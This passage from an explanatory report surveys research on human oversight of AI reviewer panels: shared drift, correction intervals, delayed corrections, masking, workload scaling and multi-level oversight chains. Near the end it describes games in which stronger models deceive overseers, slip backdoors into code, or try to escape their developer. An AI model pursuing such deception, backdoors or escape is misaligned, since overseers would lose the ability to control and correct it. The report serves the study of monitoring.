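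Three checks clearly beat none in both tests. The evidence for growing gaps between checks is weaker. On the related-work sections, the five schedules with checks differed by at most 0.2 points, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18. On the web pages, one schedule with growing gaps scored highest, but the other scored lower than the schedule with nearly even spacing. Late checks had a clearer disadvantage, since on the related-work sections they required more than three times as much reading as the earliest checks for about the same quality.

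The model fits misunderstandings, which early feedback can correct for the rest of the task. It fits less well when serious mistakes can appear at any stage, because a schedule with all its checks at the start would miss late ones. Luo and Ding suggest placing the last check at the end of the task, so that a person sees the finished work, and spacing the earlier checks by the same principle.

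## When AI reviewers influence one another: conditions for agreement that stays accurate

AI reviewers that see one another's verdicts can agree more while becoming less accurate. Similar reviewers may make the same errors even if they never communicate, but communication also lets one reviewer's error spread to the others. An error can spread in minutes if reviewers discuss an output before voting, or over weeks if an operator puts past verdicts into the reviewers' prompts or training data.

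Discussion doesn't necessarily favour whoever is right. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compared an AI agent's answers to questions with and without messages from other agents. Wrong messages misled the agent much more than correct ones helped it.

### Two models of influence

Suppose each reviewer scores an output from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be good. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, every agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, including its own:

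new x_i = w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + … + w_in x_n

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If every reviewer can influence every other, directly or through others, and gives its own score some weight, they all end up with the same score. That score is an average of the starting scores, weighted by each reviewer's influence.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added fixed starting views in 1990. In their model, each agent is only partly open to influence, by a share λ, and otherwise returns to the view it started with:

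new x_i = λ × (weighted average of the opinions it sees) + (1 − λ) × (starting x_i)

If three reviewers start at 40, 50 and 60 and have equal influence, they all end at 50 in DeGroot's model. If they also keep giving weight to their starting views, with λ = 0.5, they end at 45, 50 and 55, so some of their disagreement remains.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026) explain in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that, in both models, no opinion can leave the range of the starting opinions. Communication also adds no information about the output. If a careful human would have given the output 70, the three reviewers agree after talking, but their average is still 20 points too low, as it was before.

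### How agreement can grow while accuracy falls

The result is worse if all the reviewers also drift in the same direction. Suppose the human score is 50, the three reviewers again start at 40, 50 and 60, and in each round every reviewer moves halfway towards the group's average and then drifts up by half a point.

| Round | Gap between highest and lowest score | Error of the average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
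| 0 | 20 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 5 points | 1 point |
| 4 | 1.3 points | 2 points |
| 8 | 0.1 points | 4 points |

An operator who monitored only agreement would think the panel was improving every round. Averaging removes the differences between the reviewers, which were the only visible sign of error, but does not reduce the drift they share.

### How often people must correct a shared drift

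A simple calculation shows how often people would have to step in. Let the shared error grow by *d* points per round, and let people check and correct the reviewers every *h* rounds. Each correction removes a share *r* of the accumulated error, which is the correction strength. If the error is *P* just before a correction, it is (1 − *r*)*P* just after, and it then grows by *dh* until the next one. Once this cycle has settled, the error returns to the same peak each time:

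P = (1 − r)P + dh, so P = dh/r

To keep the peak within a tolerance *E*, people therefore need

h ≤ rE/d

With a correction strength of 0.8, a tolerance of five points and a drift of half a point per round, the interval between checks can be at most 0.8 × 5/0.5 = 8 rounds. Doubling the drift or halving the tolerance would reduce it to four. Unlike the cost-based interval described earlier, this one keeps the error below a fixed limit whatever the checks cost. This example follows from the assumptions, and real drift is unlikely to be this steady.

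Further discussion among the reviewers can't provide the correction. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two situations leave identical records but require different verdicts, no monitor that reads only the record can be right in both, and adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. In the refund example, reviewers that see only the replies can't detect that the policy has changed. The missing information has to come from outside the replies, from a person or a reference such as the policy text.

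The paper also has a formula for errors that arrive suddenly, which fits a chain of reviewers that each build on the previous one's verdict. If each step is right with probability at least *p*, given that all earlier steps were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with probability at least *p*^*L*. Keeping this above a target τ limits the number of steps between checks to

L ≤ ln τ / ln p

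With *p* = 0.95, people can leave 13 steps unchecked if the target is a 50% chance of success. That is a low target, however, and a 90% target reduces the limit to two steps.

Reviewers may also differ in how fast they drift. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes a theoretical model of delegated AI systems in which each component has its own safe period of autonomy, and people must check it at least once per period. Components that drift faster get more frequent checks, just as reviewers would if an operator applied h ≤ rE/d to each one separately.

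### Correcting only some of the reviewers

People may have time to correct only *m* of the *n* reviewers and hope that the others follow. Suppose all 20 reviewers are five points off, and people correct two of them so that those two are only one point off. Once the panel has averaged its views, everyone is 4.6 points off. The corrections have removed only 8% of the error, because the 18 uncorrected reviewers outweigh the other two in the average.

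In general, if the reviewers have equal influence and average quickly compared with the time between checks, the effective correction strength is *r* × *m*/*n*, and the condition becomes

h ≤ (m/n) × rE/d

If people correct two reviewers out of 20, the interval between corrections can be at most 0.8 rounds, so correcting them every round isn't enough, and the peak error would settle at 6.25 points. People would have to correct at least three of the 20 in each round.

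The number of reviewers matters less if one of them has a lot of influence. The table adds a case where every reviewer gives half its weight to a lead reviewer and spreads the other half evenly over the whole panel. All figures use the same drift, tolerance and correction strength as before.

| Reviewers in the panel | Longest interval if people correct all of them | If they correct two ordinary reviewers | If they correct only a lead reviewer |
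| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 rounds | 3.2 rounds | 4.8 rounds |
| 10 | 8 rounds | 1.6 rounds | 4.4 rounds |
| 20 | 8 rounds | 0.8 rounds | 4.2 rounds |
| 40 | 8 rounds | 0.4 rounds | 4.1 rounds |

The second and third columns start from a panel without a leader. A lead reviewer makes corrections efficient but spreads its own mistakes with equal efficiency.

Adding reviewers can reduce the error in their average score if they drift independently, but it doesn't reduce any drift they share. Suppose each of 20 reviewers moves by two points in a typical round, in a random direction. After eight rounds, a single reviewer would typically be 5.7 points off, but the average of all 20 would be only 1.3 points off, because most of the moves cancel.

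A larger panel loses even this advantage if people keep correcting only two reviewers. As the panel grows, the average drifts less, but each correction has less effect on it. With checks every eight rounds, the typical peak error of the average settles at about 3.2 points for both 20 and 200 reviewers. A larger panel therefore reduces this error only if people correct a similar share of its reviewers.

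### When corrections arrive late

So far we have assumed that corrections take effect immediately. In practice, people need time to judge outputs and rewrite instructions, and the AI reviewers may have changed by the time the corrections are ready. In *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Itkin (2026) works out when late corrections do more harm than good.

In the simplest version of the model, people correct an error *e* every round, but each correction is based on the error as it stood δ rounds earlier. The gain β is the share of that old error that each correction subtracts:

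e(t + 1) = e(t) − β × e(t − δ)

Itkin shows that the error dies out only if the gain is positive and below

2 sin(π / (2(2δ + 1)))

Without delay, the limit on the gain is 2. It falls to 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two, 0.45 for three and 0.28 for five. The table shows how an error of ten points changes with a delay of two rounds, once with a gain below the limit and once with a gain above it.

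| Round | Error with a gain of 0.3 | Error with a gain of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −14.0 |
| 4 | −1.1 | −15.6 |
| 6 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | −1.6 | 21.5 |

The first three corrections all respond to the original ten-point error. With a gain of 0.8, each subtracts eight points, for a total of 24. The reviewers become far too strict, the next corrections overshoot in the other direction, and the swings keep growing.

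An operator can avoid this by waiting until one correction has taken effect before measuring the next error. No error then gets corrected twice, and a correction strength of 0.8 is safe at any delay. The wait has a price, because the reviewers go on drifting while people prepare the correction. In the earlier calculation, a delay of δ rounds adds *d*δ to the peak error, so the condition becomes

h ≤ rE/d − rδ

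With a delay of two rounds, the longest interval in the example falls from 8 rounds to 6.4. The formula holds when the interval is no shorter than the delay.

Influence between reviewers can narrow the margin further. In Itkin's full model, agents also move towards their neighbours' views, which may reach them late too. If messages and corrections have the same delay, the sum of the neighbours' influence and the correction gain has to stay below the limit. With a delay of two rounds, if the reviewers' influence on one another has a combined strength of 0.4, the correction gain has to stay below about 0.22. The proofs assume a linear model in which any two agents influence each other equally strongly.

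The model can also be used to decide where to place a limited number of correctors, agents with access to verified evidence. Itkin's procedure adds them one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how far errors can travel in the network. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In a simulated network of three tight groups of five agents, joined by single links, placing eight correctors this way lowered the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement did almost as well, lowering it to 2.5 on average, while choosing the agents with the most connections lowered it only to 2.9. The 63% guarantee doesn't extend to every measure of error, and in one of Itkin's examples, the placement that does better on this measure has the larger average squared error.

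The evidence that late corrections destabilise real AI agents is weak. In one experiment, agents built on six language models estimated eight numerical quantities. A program with access to the right answers calculated each correction, and the agents were prompted to follow it. With a gain of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, which is above the limit, the group's estimates swung from clearly too high to clearly too low, or the reverse, in 58–100% of runs, depending on the model. Without delay, this happened in 0–4% of runs. These results match the theory, but the agents were following a correction rule that the experiment imposed on them.

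A second experiment was closer to ordinary fact-checking. Three agents discussed each of 400 factual questions with four others that always gave wrong answers, and an AI verifier commented either immediately or five rounds late. Itkin couldn't tell whether the delay made errors fluctuate more or less, mainly because the agents often declined to answer. The share of correct answers was about one percentage point higher with the delay, a difference that could easily be chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that late verification made the answers worse.

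### Do language models average one another's views?

The calculations for partial correction assume that reviewers move towards one another's views as the averaging models describe. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested this assumption on eight fairly small language models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received two percentages, its own stated belief in a claim and a peer's, and then gave an updated belief. The claims included true statements, common misconceptions and open questions.

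In 22–68% of cases, the models broke the averaging rule by adopting a belief outside the range of the two they had seen. Part of this was not due to the peer, since the models also changed their beliefs when they received no message. Counting only moves that went against the direction of those unprompted changes, the rate was 4–13% for seven of the models and 38% for the smallest. In groups of 12 real agents, the gap between the most extreme beliefs widened in 6–26% of rounds, which cannot happen under pure averaging.

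Shared drift was the more serious failure for oversight. In an average exchange about a false claim, the beliefs of two Qwen2.5-1.5B agents rose by 9.6 percentage points, almost exactly as much as for a true claim. These agents tended to agree, and a single exchange exceeded the five-point tolerance in the earlier example. Dhayalkar also used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. Groups built on four of the eight models usually ended up believing the false claims. Among the real groups of 12, Gemma-3-4B agents finished with an average belief of 79% in false claims, whereas discussion moved Llama-3.1-8B agents towards the truth, and they finished at 14%.

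Single exchanges don't always predict which way a group will move. Qwen2.5-7B's belief in false claims fell slightly in the average exchange, but its groups still finished at 73%. The average covered all combinations of starting beliefs, and a group may spend most of its time in combinations where belief tends to rise. An operator would therefore do better to have a whole panel discuss outputs that people have already judged, and see where it ends up.

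How agents were connected made little difference in Dhayalkar's tests. Changing who could talk to whom moved a real group's final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. *Contagion Networks* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for agents that evaluate one another's work, finding that whether they form a chain or are all connected determines how one evaluator's preferences spread. It tracks preferences between strategies in small groups, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that rearranging a panel will make it accurate.

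### Whether a corrected minority can pull the rest along

Dhayalkar's simulations also included stubborn agents, whose belief went back to 95% after every round. When a tenth of the group was stubborn, the group's average belief moved by at most 15 points over the 30 rounds. If the other agents had moved halfway towards a randomly chosen neighbour each round, their average would have risen by about 35 points. The stubborn agents also reduced the share of runs that reached consensus, from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 100% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B.

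If AI reviewers behave like this, the condition with *m*/*n* is too optimistic, because the uncorrected reviewers follow the corrected ones even less than averaging predicts. The test differs from human correction, though, because the stubborn agents apparently held the same 95% belief in every claim, including false ones. It therefore shows how little a fixed minority moves a group, not how well a minority can bring the group back to the truth. Dhayalkar also didn't repeat this test with real groups.

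Larger and newer models differ widely in how far they follow a group. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) had six agents built on the same model discuss a question in ordinary text. Agents nearly converged when they used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, with final opinions spread over 3.0 and 4.6 points respectively on a 100-point scale. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max, the spread stayed between 59 and 76 points. A correction to one reviewer might spread through a panel of models that converge, but would probably stop at that reviewer in a panel of models that don't.

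How a model responds to one other agent is a poor guide to how it responds to a group. DeepSeek moved furthest towards one other agent's opinion, by 0.43 points for every point by which that opinion changed, but hardly moved when a group argued against it. Claude moved by only 0.15 points for a single opinion, by 0.42 when five agents gave the same number, and by 0.22 when a group argued in text. Across 16 models, the more a model moved in response to a group arguing in text, the more a society of such agents tended to converge (the correlation between that response and the final spread of opinions was −0.70). An operator who wants to know whether corrections spread should measure this in the arrangement the panel uses.

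None of Yang's five main models tended to move away from an opposing opinion, whereas 5–24% of individual updates in Dhayalkar's tests moved away from one. Yang's models were much larger, and Yang looked at average responses instead of individual updates, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

### When a model's own prior decides

A group may also converge on its model's default opinion. Yang tests for this by starting groups from different average opinions and comparing where they finish. On debatable questions such as remote work, every model's groups finished about where they had started. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups finished near zero agreement wherever they began, because the models' default answer was already correct. Gemini groups stayed near their starting opinion even on this claim, so those that began by accepting it still accepted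 it at the end.

The pull of a prior can be weak in each round and still decide much of the outcome. If agents give a weight γ to their neighbours, η to the model's prior and the rest to their own starting view, Yang shows that the final average is

(1 − κ) × (starting average) + κ × (prior), where κ = η/(1 − γ)

With 80% of the weight on neighbours and 10% on the prior, κ is 0.5, so the prior makes up half of the panel's final score. If people have just given each reviewer a new standard under which a certain reply scores 50, while the model's prior would give it 80, the panel would settle at 65.

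Whether this is good depends on the prior. It protects a panel against nonsense that the model recognises, but it hinders people who introduce a rule the model has never seen. Yang's test can show which of the two forces determines the outcome.

Pokharel and Dantu found signs of a similar pull, which they call a hidden anchor. Three agents discussed which disease would explain a list of symptoms. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability that an agent gave to the correct disease rose more than ten points above every agent's starting value in 77% of runs, which averaging can't produce. A model with hidden anchors also predicted the changes in unseen runs much better than the averaging models did, explaining 44% of the variation instead of about 5%. But for Qwen3-32B, adding anchors didn't improve the predictions' average accuracy, and for gpt-oss-20b it made the predictions much worse. So the clear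 evidence comes from one model and ten medical cases. Llama's groups also settled on the right disease least often, in 43% of runs compared with 57% for the other two, so moving beyond the starting range wasn't a sign of quality.

If reviewers have such anchors, a correction may wear off. The fitted pull moved reviewers about 35% of the remaining distance back to their anchors each round. At that rate, a reviewer moved away from its anchor would keep only about 42% of the correction after two rounds, even if all its colleagues had received the same correction. Individual estimates of the pull were very uncertain, so this is only an illustration. It suggests measuring the correction strength *r* some rounds after a correction instead of immediately, and putting the new standard into the reviewers' permanent instructions so that they read it every time.

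### Training on the reviewers' own verdicts

Influence lasts longer when it enters a model's training. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent produces a response, an evaluator judges it, and the agent adapts. If the evaluator prefers longer answers, the agent learns to write them. When an operator then trains new reviewers on the old reviewers' verdicts, the new reviewers learn the same preference.

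The drift calculation applies here with small changes. Suppose each generation learns from a mixture in which a share *w* of the verdicts comes from people and the rest from the previous generation, and training adds *d* points of error in the same direction each time. If a reviewer's error is the average error of the verdicts it learned from, plus *d*, the error settles at *d*/*w* over successive generations. When each generation adds half a point, the error settles at five points with 10% human verdicts and at ten points with 5%. With no human verdicts, it grows without limit. Real training is much more complicated, but the calculation shows why even a small share of human verdicts could matter, provided they are recent enough to reflect the current standard.

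Experiments on text generation give some support for keeping human data. Li and colleagues reproduce results from a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, who repeatedly trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on text from its own previous generation. Models trained with 10% of the original data predicted real text better than those trained with none. But the models with original data also trained for ten passes over the data in each generation and the others for five, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from the human data.

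In other studies that Li and colleagues review, the benefit depends on how an operator mixes the data. Errors can stay bounded if each generation trains on all the real and synthetic data collected so far, but models trained on a fixed-size sample of that growing pool can still get worse. In some regression models, a mismatch between real and synthetic data left an error that never disappeared. These findings are about models that generate text or fit curves, and a reviewer trained on pass-or-flag verdicts may behave differently.

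## How the human workload grows with the size of the system

As a system grows, the number of human checks it needs can stay nearly the same, rise in proportion or rise faster. This depends on what the checks are for and on whether the system gains outputs, categories, processing steps or levels of oversight. Little research addresses the question directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

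### More outputs

People need about 385 checks to estimate one overall share to within five percentage points, almost regardless of the volume of outputs. Keeping up with drift takes more work as volume grows, because the best frequency for rounds of checks rises with the square root of volume. A system with 100 times as many outputs would need rounds of the same size ten times as often.

The number of checks stays fixed only if the operator can tolerate an error in the fault count that grows with the number of outputs. Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty and the operator wants to estimate the number of faults each week to within 500. At 100,000 outputs a week, 500 faults are half a percentage point, and estimating the fault rate that precisely takes about 3,000 checks. At a million outputs, 500 faults are only 0.05 points, which takes about 231,000 checks.

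The number of human checks needed to correct faulty outputs grows in proportion to the number of outputs. In the running example, the earlier AI reviewers flag 6,300 outputs a week, 1,400 of them faulty, so people find two faults in every nine flagged outputs they check. To remove half of the 2,000 weekly faults, they need 4,500 checks, or about 11 full-time checkers. That is 4.5% of the 100,000 weekly outputs. At a million outputs a week, the same share is 45,000 checks, or about 113 checkers. Better AI reviewers would reduce this share.

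### More categories

An average can hide a category in which the AI reviewers do badly, such as one language or one type of customer request. If an operator wants a margin of error of five points in each of 20 categories, people would have to do 385 checks per category, or 7,700 in total. Even then, each estimate has a 5% chance of being off by more than the margin, so the chance that at least one of the 20 is off by that much is 64%.

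To have 95% confidence in all 20 estimates at once, the operator can allow each only a 0.25% chance of missing. The multiplier in the sample-size formula then rises from 1.96 to 3.02:

n = 3.02² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 914 checks per category

The table shows how this illustrative calculation changes with the number of categories.

| Categories | Checks per category | Checks in total | Weeks at 400 checks a week |
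| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 1 |
| 5 | 664 | 3,320 | 8 |
| 20 | 914 | 18,280 | 46 |
| 100 | 1,212 | 121,200 | 303 |

The total number of human checks grows slightly faster than the number of categories. Going from 20 to 100 categories multiplies the categories by five and the checks by 6.6, because each category needs more checks to keep the same joint confidence. For example, in an audit that finds no faults, people need about ln(*k*/0.05)/*f* checks per category to show with joint 95% confidence that fewer than a share *f* of outputs are faulty in each of *k* categories. For a limit of 1%, that is 300 checks for a single category, 600 per category for 20 categories and 760 per category for 100.

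With one checker, the first results for 20 categories would be almost a year old by the time the last ones arrived, and drift could have made them worthless. An ordinary random audit of 400 outputs can't supply the samples needed for each category, because a category that makes up 1% of the stream would contribute only about four.

### The share that someone must review

*Minimal Oversight* derives a formula for how much review a quality target requires. In its model, a system produces *N* outputs, of which a share *a* are good. A corrector, which can be a person or another AI system, reviews *K* of them and repairs a share *c* of the faults it encounters. The share of good outputs after correction is

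q = a + (1 − a) × c × K/N

To reach a target *q*\*, the corrector must therefore review at least this share:

K/N ≥ (q\* − a) / ((1 − a) × c)

In the paper's example, 55% of outputs are good before correction, the corrector repairs 65% of faults, and the target is 80%. The share of outputs that must be reviewed is therefore 0.25/0.2925, or about 85%. Reviewing every output would raise quality only to 84%, so a target above that would require a more capable system, a better corrector or easier subtasks.

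Systems that start out much better can also need a lot of review. In the running example, 98% of outputs are good. If people repair 80% of the faults in the outputs they review, they must review 62.5% of all outputs to raise the good share to 99%. That would take 6,250 hours a week.

The formula assumes that the outputs people check are as likely to be faulty as the rest. If people check only outputs that the AI reviewers flagged, they can reach the same 99% with 5,625 checks, or 5.6% of the stream. Choosing well which outputs people check can therefore bring the required share below the threshold. In both cases, the required share is the same at any volume.

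### When corrections hide a weakening system

Correction also makes it harder to see how good the system is without it. *Minimal Oversight* calls this masking and measures it with a masking index, which is quality after correction divided by quality before. If records indicate a success rate of 67% before correction and the corrector repairs 70% of the faults, the success rate rises to about 90%, and the masking index is 0.90/0.67, or about 1.35.

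Suppose the share of good outputs from a system falls from 90% to 80%, and correctors review everything and repair 90% of the faults. Quality after correction falls only from 99% to 98%, although the system now makes twice as many faults. An operator who sees 98% might halve the amount of review. Quality would then fall to 89%, compared with 94.5% if the system still produced 90% good outputs.

In the paper's simulations, a rule that granted autonomy based on corrected results granted 36% too much. Masking also grew along a chain in which each step used the previous step's corrected output, with the index rising from 1.77 at the first step to 2.20 at the fifth.

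The proposed remedy is to record quality before and after correction at every handover, and to base decisions about autonomy on the quality before correction. A random audit can measure this if people judge the outputs before anyone corrects the flagged ones.

### How long a complex workflow can run alone

A system also grows when its workflow gains more steps, tools and possible routes. *Minimal Oversight* estimates how long such a workflow can run before people must intervene:

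T = (C − q\* − bH) / d

*C* is the best quality the workflow can deliver, *q*\* is the target and *d* is the loss of quality per period from drift. *H* measures complexity in bits. A choice between two equally likely routes adds one bit, and unpredictable tool use and timing add more. Each bit lowers quality by *b*, which was about 0.02 in the simulations. Without the complexity term, this becomes the earlier condition h ≤ rE/d for corrections that remove the whole error, with *C* − *q*\* as the tolerance.

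The paper applies the formula to a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items. One AI system writes code, another reviews it, three parallel checks follow and a final step determines whether the code is merged. The best quality is 0.86, the target is 0.75 and the penalty for complexity is 0.046, which leaves a buffer of 0.064. If quality drifts down by 0.012 per period, the workflow can run for about 5.3 periods before the buffer runs out.

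A little extra complexity would use up this buffer. Adding one two-way choice would shorten the time to 3.7 periods, and adding two would shorten it to 2.0. Adding four would leave no buffer, so the workflow could not meet the target even right after a check. This assumes the added choices change nothing else.

The formula gives the average time until quality falls below the target, and a few long runs pull that average up. If drift is noisy, this happens sooner than the average in more than half of cases. The formula's times were also about 20% too long in the simulations, so people should check well before the time it gives.

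The paper's results rest on different kinds of support:

| Result | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Share that the corrector must review | Derived for a simplified model in which each output is good or faulty |
| Masking index | Derived for the same model |
| Limit on how much information can pass reliably through a reviewed system | Proved for reviews chosen at random, without regard to the task or past results |
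| Constant loss of quality per bit of complexity | Approximation for small changes, with the size of the loss estimated in simulations |
| Time before intervention | Derived for constant drift; simulations confirm that doubling drift halves the time |
| Growth of masking along a chain | Simulated |

The simulations use the same assumptions as the formulas, so they test the mathematics more than its fit to real systems. In both, the system never adapts to the corrector, and the corrector repairs the same share of faults however many outputs it must review.

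### More objectives and more parties

An operator may also add standards for judging outputs, and people or AI systems that must agree on those standards. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this agreement requires for *M* objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy, and *N* agents, counting both humans and AI systems.

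Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents begin with different information and different beliefs about how likely each situation is. For each objective, Nayebi's protocol works as follows:

1. Agents tell one another what score they expect.
2. On hearing a message, an agent rules out the situations in which the sender would have said something else.
3. The agents repeat this until their beliefs are compatible with a common starting belief, which they then adopt.
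4. They continue exchanging expectations until, with high probability, every pair of agents differs by at most a tolerance ε.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, no protocol of any kind can reach agreement with fewer bits than a constant times

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum. Doubling the number of agents, for example from one person and five AI reviewers to one person and 11 AI reviewers, quadruples it. Greater precision adds less to the minimum, since reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it.

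Nayebi proves a higher minimum for agents that first establish a common starting belief by a particular method and change their views only gradually with each bit. This minimum also grows in proportion to the number of possible situations, *D*. *D* can be very large, because 20 yes-or-no features can distinguish more than a million situations.

An operator can't turn these results into a number of human checks. The formulas don't specify the constant factor, and they count bits sent by all agents, including those that AI systems easily exchange among themselves. They also describe the worst case, so ordinary objectives may need much less communication. Nayebi shows that agreement is always possible in the model, but the number of messages that guarantees it contains a term that grows with *N*⁷. Doubling the number of agents multiplies that term by 128 but the minimum by only four, so the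 worst-case growth rate remains largely unknown.

The agents in this part of the analysis are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and know how one another's information is structured. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard even for them, it can only be harder for real people and AI systems. He also derives a guarantee for agents with limited computing power. With two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, they are guaranteed to agree within a number of steps that has about 19 trillion digits. This is only an upper bound for one protocol, so it is not evidence that real agreement takes anywhere near that long.

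If agents learn by sampling situations and disagree only about a very rare one, the number of samples they need grows roughly in proportion to its rarity, just as auditors need more random checks to find a rarer fault. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly.

If only three of the 20 categories in the earlier calculation were critical and people checked only those, they would need about 573 checks in each for the same margin and joint confidence. The total would be about 1,720 checks, which would take a little over four weeks instead of 46.

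### Chains in which each AI level oversees a stronger one

People could also try to keep their own workload small by checking only the weakest AI system directly. That system would then oversee a somewhat stronger one, which would oversee an even stronger one. If this worked, human effort would not have to grow with the ability of the strongest system.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how likely such a chain is to succeed. They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it. Both have Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength used in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is *E*₁ and its opponent's is *E*₂, the overseer wins with probability

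1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance of winning, while a rating 400 points below the opponent's gives it 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues relate them to a model's general ability, which they measure by its Chatbot Arena rating. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that level, its skill rises linearly with general ability until it plays so well that more ability no longer helps. The relationship can differ between overseers and opponents, because catching deception may be easier or harder than deceiving.

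### The best number of levels

Adding levels makes each step easier because it narrows the gap in ability between one level and the next. But each new level also adds a step that can fail, and every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

The calculation is simplest if skill rises equally fast with general ability for overseers and opponents. Let *G* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the strongest system, *L* the number of levels and *A* the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of the same general ability. The overall probability of success is then

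[1 / (1 + 10^((G/L − A)/400))]^L

The table shows illustrative results for a gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 5 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 200 points | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 13.1% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% |

Extra levels help only if the overseer has an advantage in the game. Engels and colleagues prove that a single level is best when neither side has an advantage. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number approaches one level for every 174 points of the gap. In the table, the overseer's advantage matters far more than the number of levels.

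### How the chains did in four games

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another and used the results to predict how whole chains would perform. The table gives the predicted success with the best number of levels, again for a gap of 400 points.

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success of the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
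| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping its developer | Overseers improve, their opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

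Debate's predicted success rate of 51.7% is much higher than those of the other games, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. For all four games, the predictions generally got worse as the gap grew.

In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the best number of levels rose with the gap, because overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, two levels were best in a middle range of gaps, and one level was best at larger gaps. Stronger attackers won more often in Backdoor Code mainly because their backdoors worked more often. They were no more likely to get a working backdoor past the overseer.

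A chain used for real oversight would need far higher success rates. Each of five levels would have to succeed 99.8% of the time to give a 99% chance that all five succeed. An operator may also have to repeat the process for every new generation of systems. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of keeping control falls to one half after 69 repetitions.

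The predicted rates are uncertain. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated the rates for chains from them, assuming that the steps are independent. That assumption is wrong if the overseers share blind spots. The opponents deceived only because they were instructed to. The study also used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer ones have since replaced. The games are simplified too, since planning an escape in a text game is very different from carrying one out.

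No later experiment seems to have tested a chain of several levels. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes itself as complementary to the study by Engels and colleagues, but its weaker overseers all judge the same agent directly.

A theoretical preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), argues that a chain can't provide a lasting guarantee even if every level passes its check, because each result applies only to the system as it was when it was checked. After a change, someone has to repeat the check, and the new version is already acting in the meantime. On this view, even people who had checked the first level thoroughly would have to check it again after each update, so their workload would depend on how often the systems change.

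According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using oversight chains of this kind in production.

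## How much checking people can do before its quality falls

A careful check takes time, attention and knowledge. The calculations so far mostly assumed all three by treating six minutes of a person's time as enough to produce a correct verdict.

### The capacity limit

Suppose *V* outputs need human review each week, each takes *L* hours, and reviewers have *C* hours available. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as

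V × L ≤ C

Checking everything in the running example would take 100,000 × 0.1 = 10,000 hours a week, or 250 full-time people.

When the work exceeds the limit, people either leave some outputs unchecked or spend less time on each. Random audits leave outputs unchecked on purpose, while an escalation queue that someone has to clear leads to hurried checks. If one person had to clear the 6,300 outputs that the earlier AI reviewers flagged each week, they would have 23 seconds for each.

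Hurried reviewers seem to become more lenient. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they could spend on each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

Naito proves that a workload growing by a constant percentage each year will eventually exceed the capacity of any team that adds a fixed number of people a year. The table shows an example in which the team can initially handle twice its workload and the workload grows by 30% a year.

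| Change | Years until the work exceeds capacity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.6 |
| Hiring 10% of the original team every year | 3.9 |
| Doubling the team at the start | 5.3 |
| Quadrupling the team at the start | 7.9 |
| Halving the growth rate to 15% | 5.0 |
| Cutting the growth rate to 7.5% | 9.6 |

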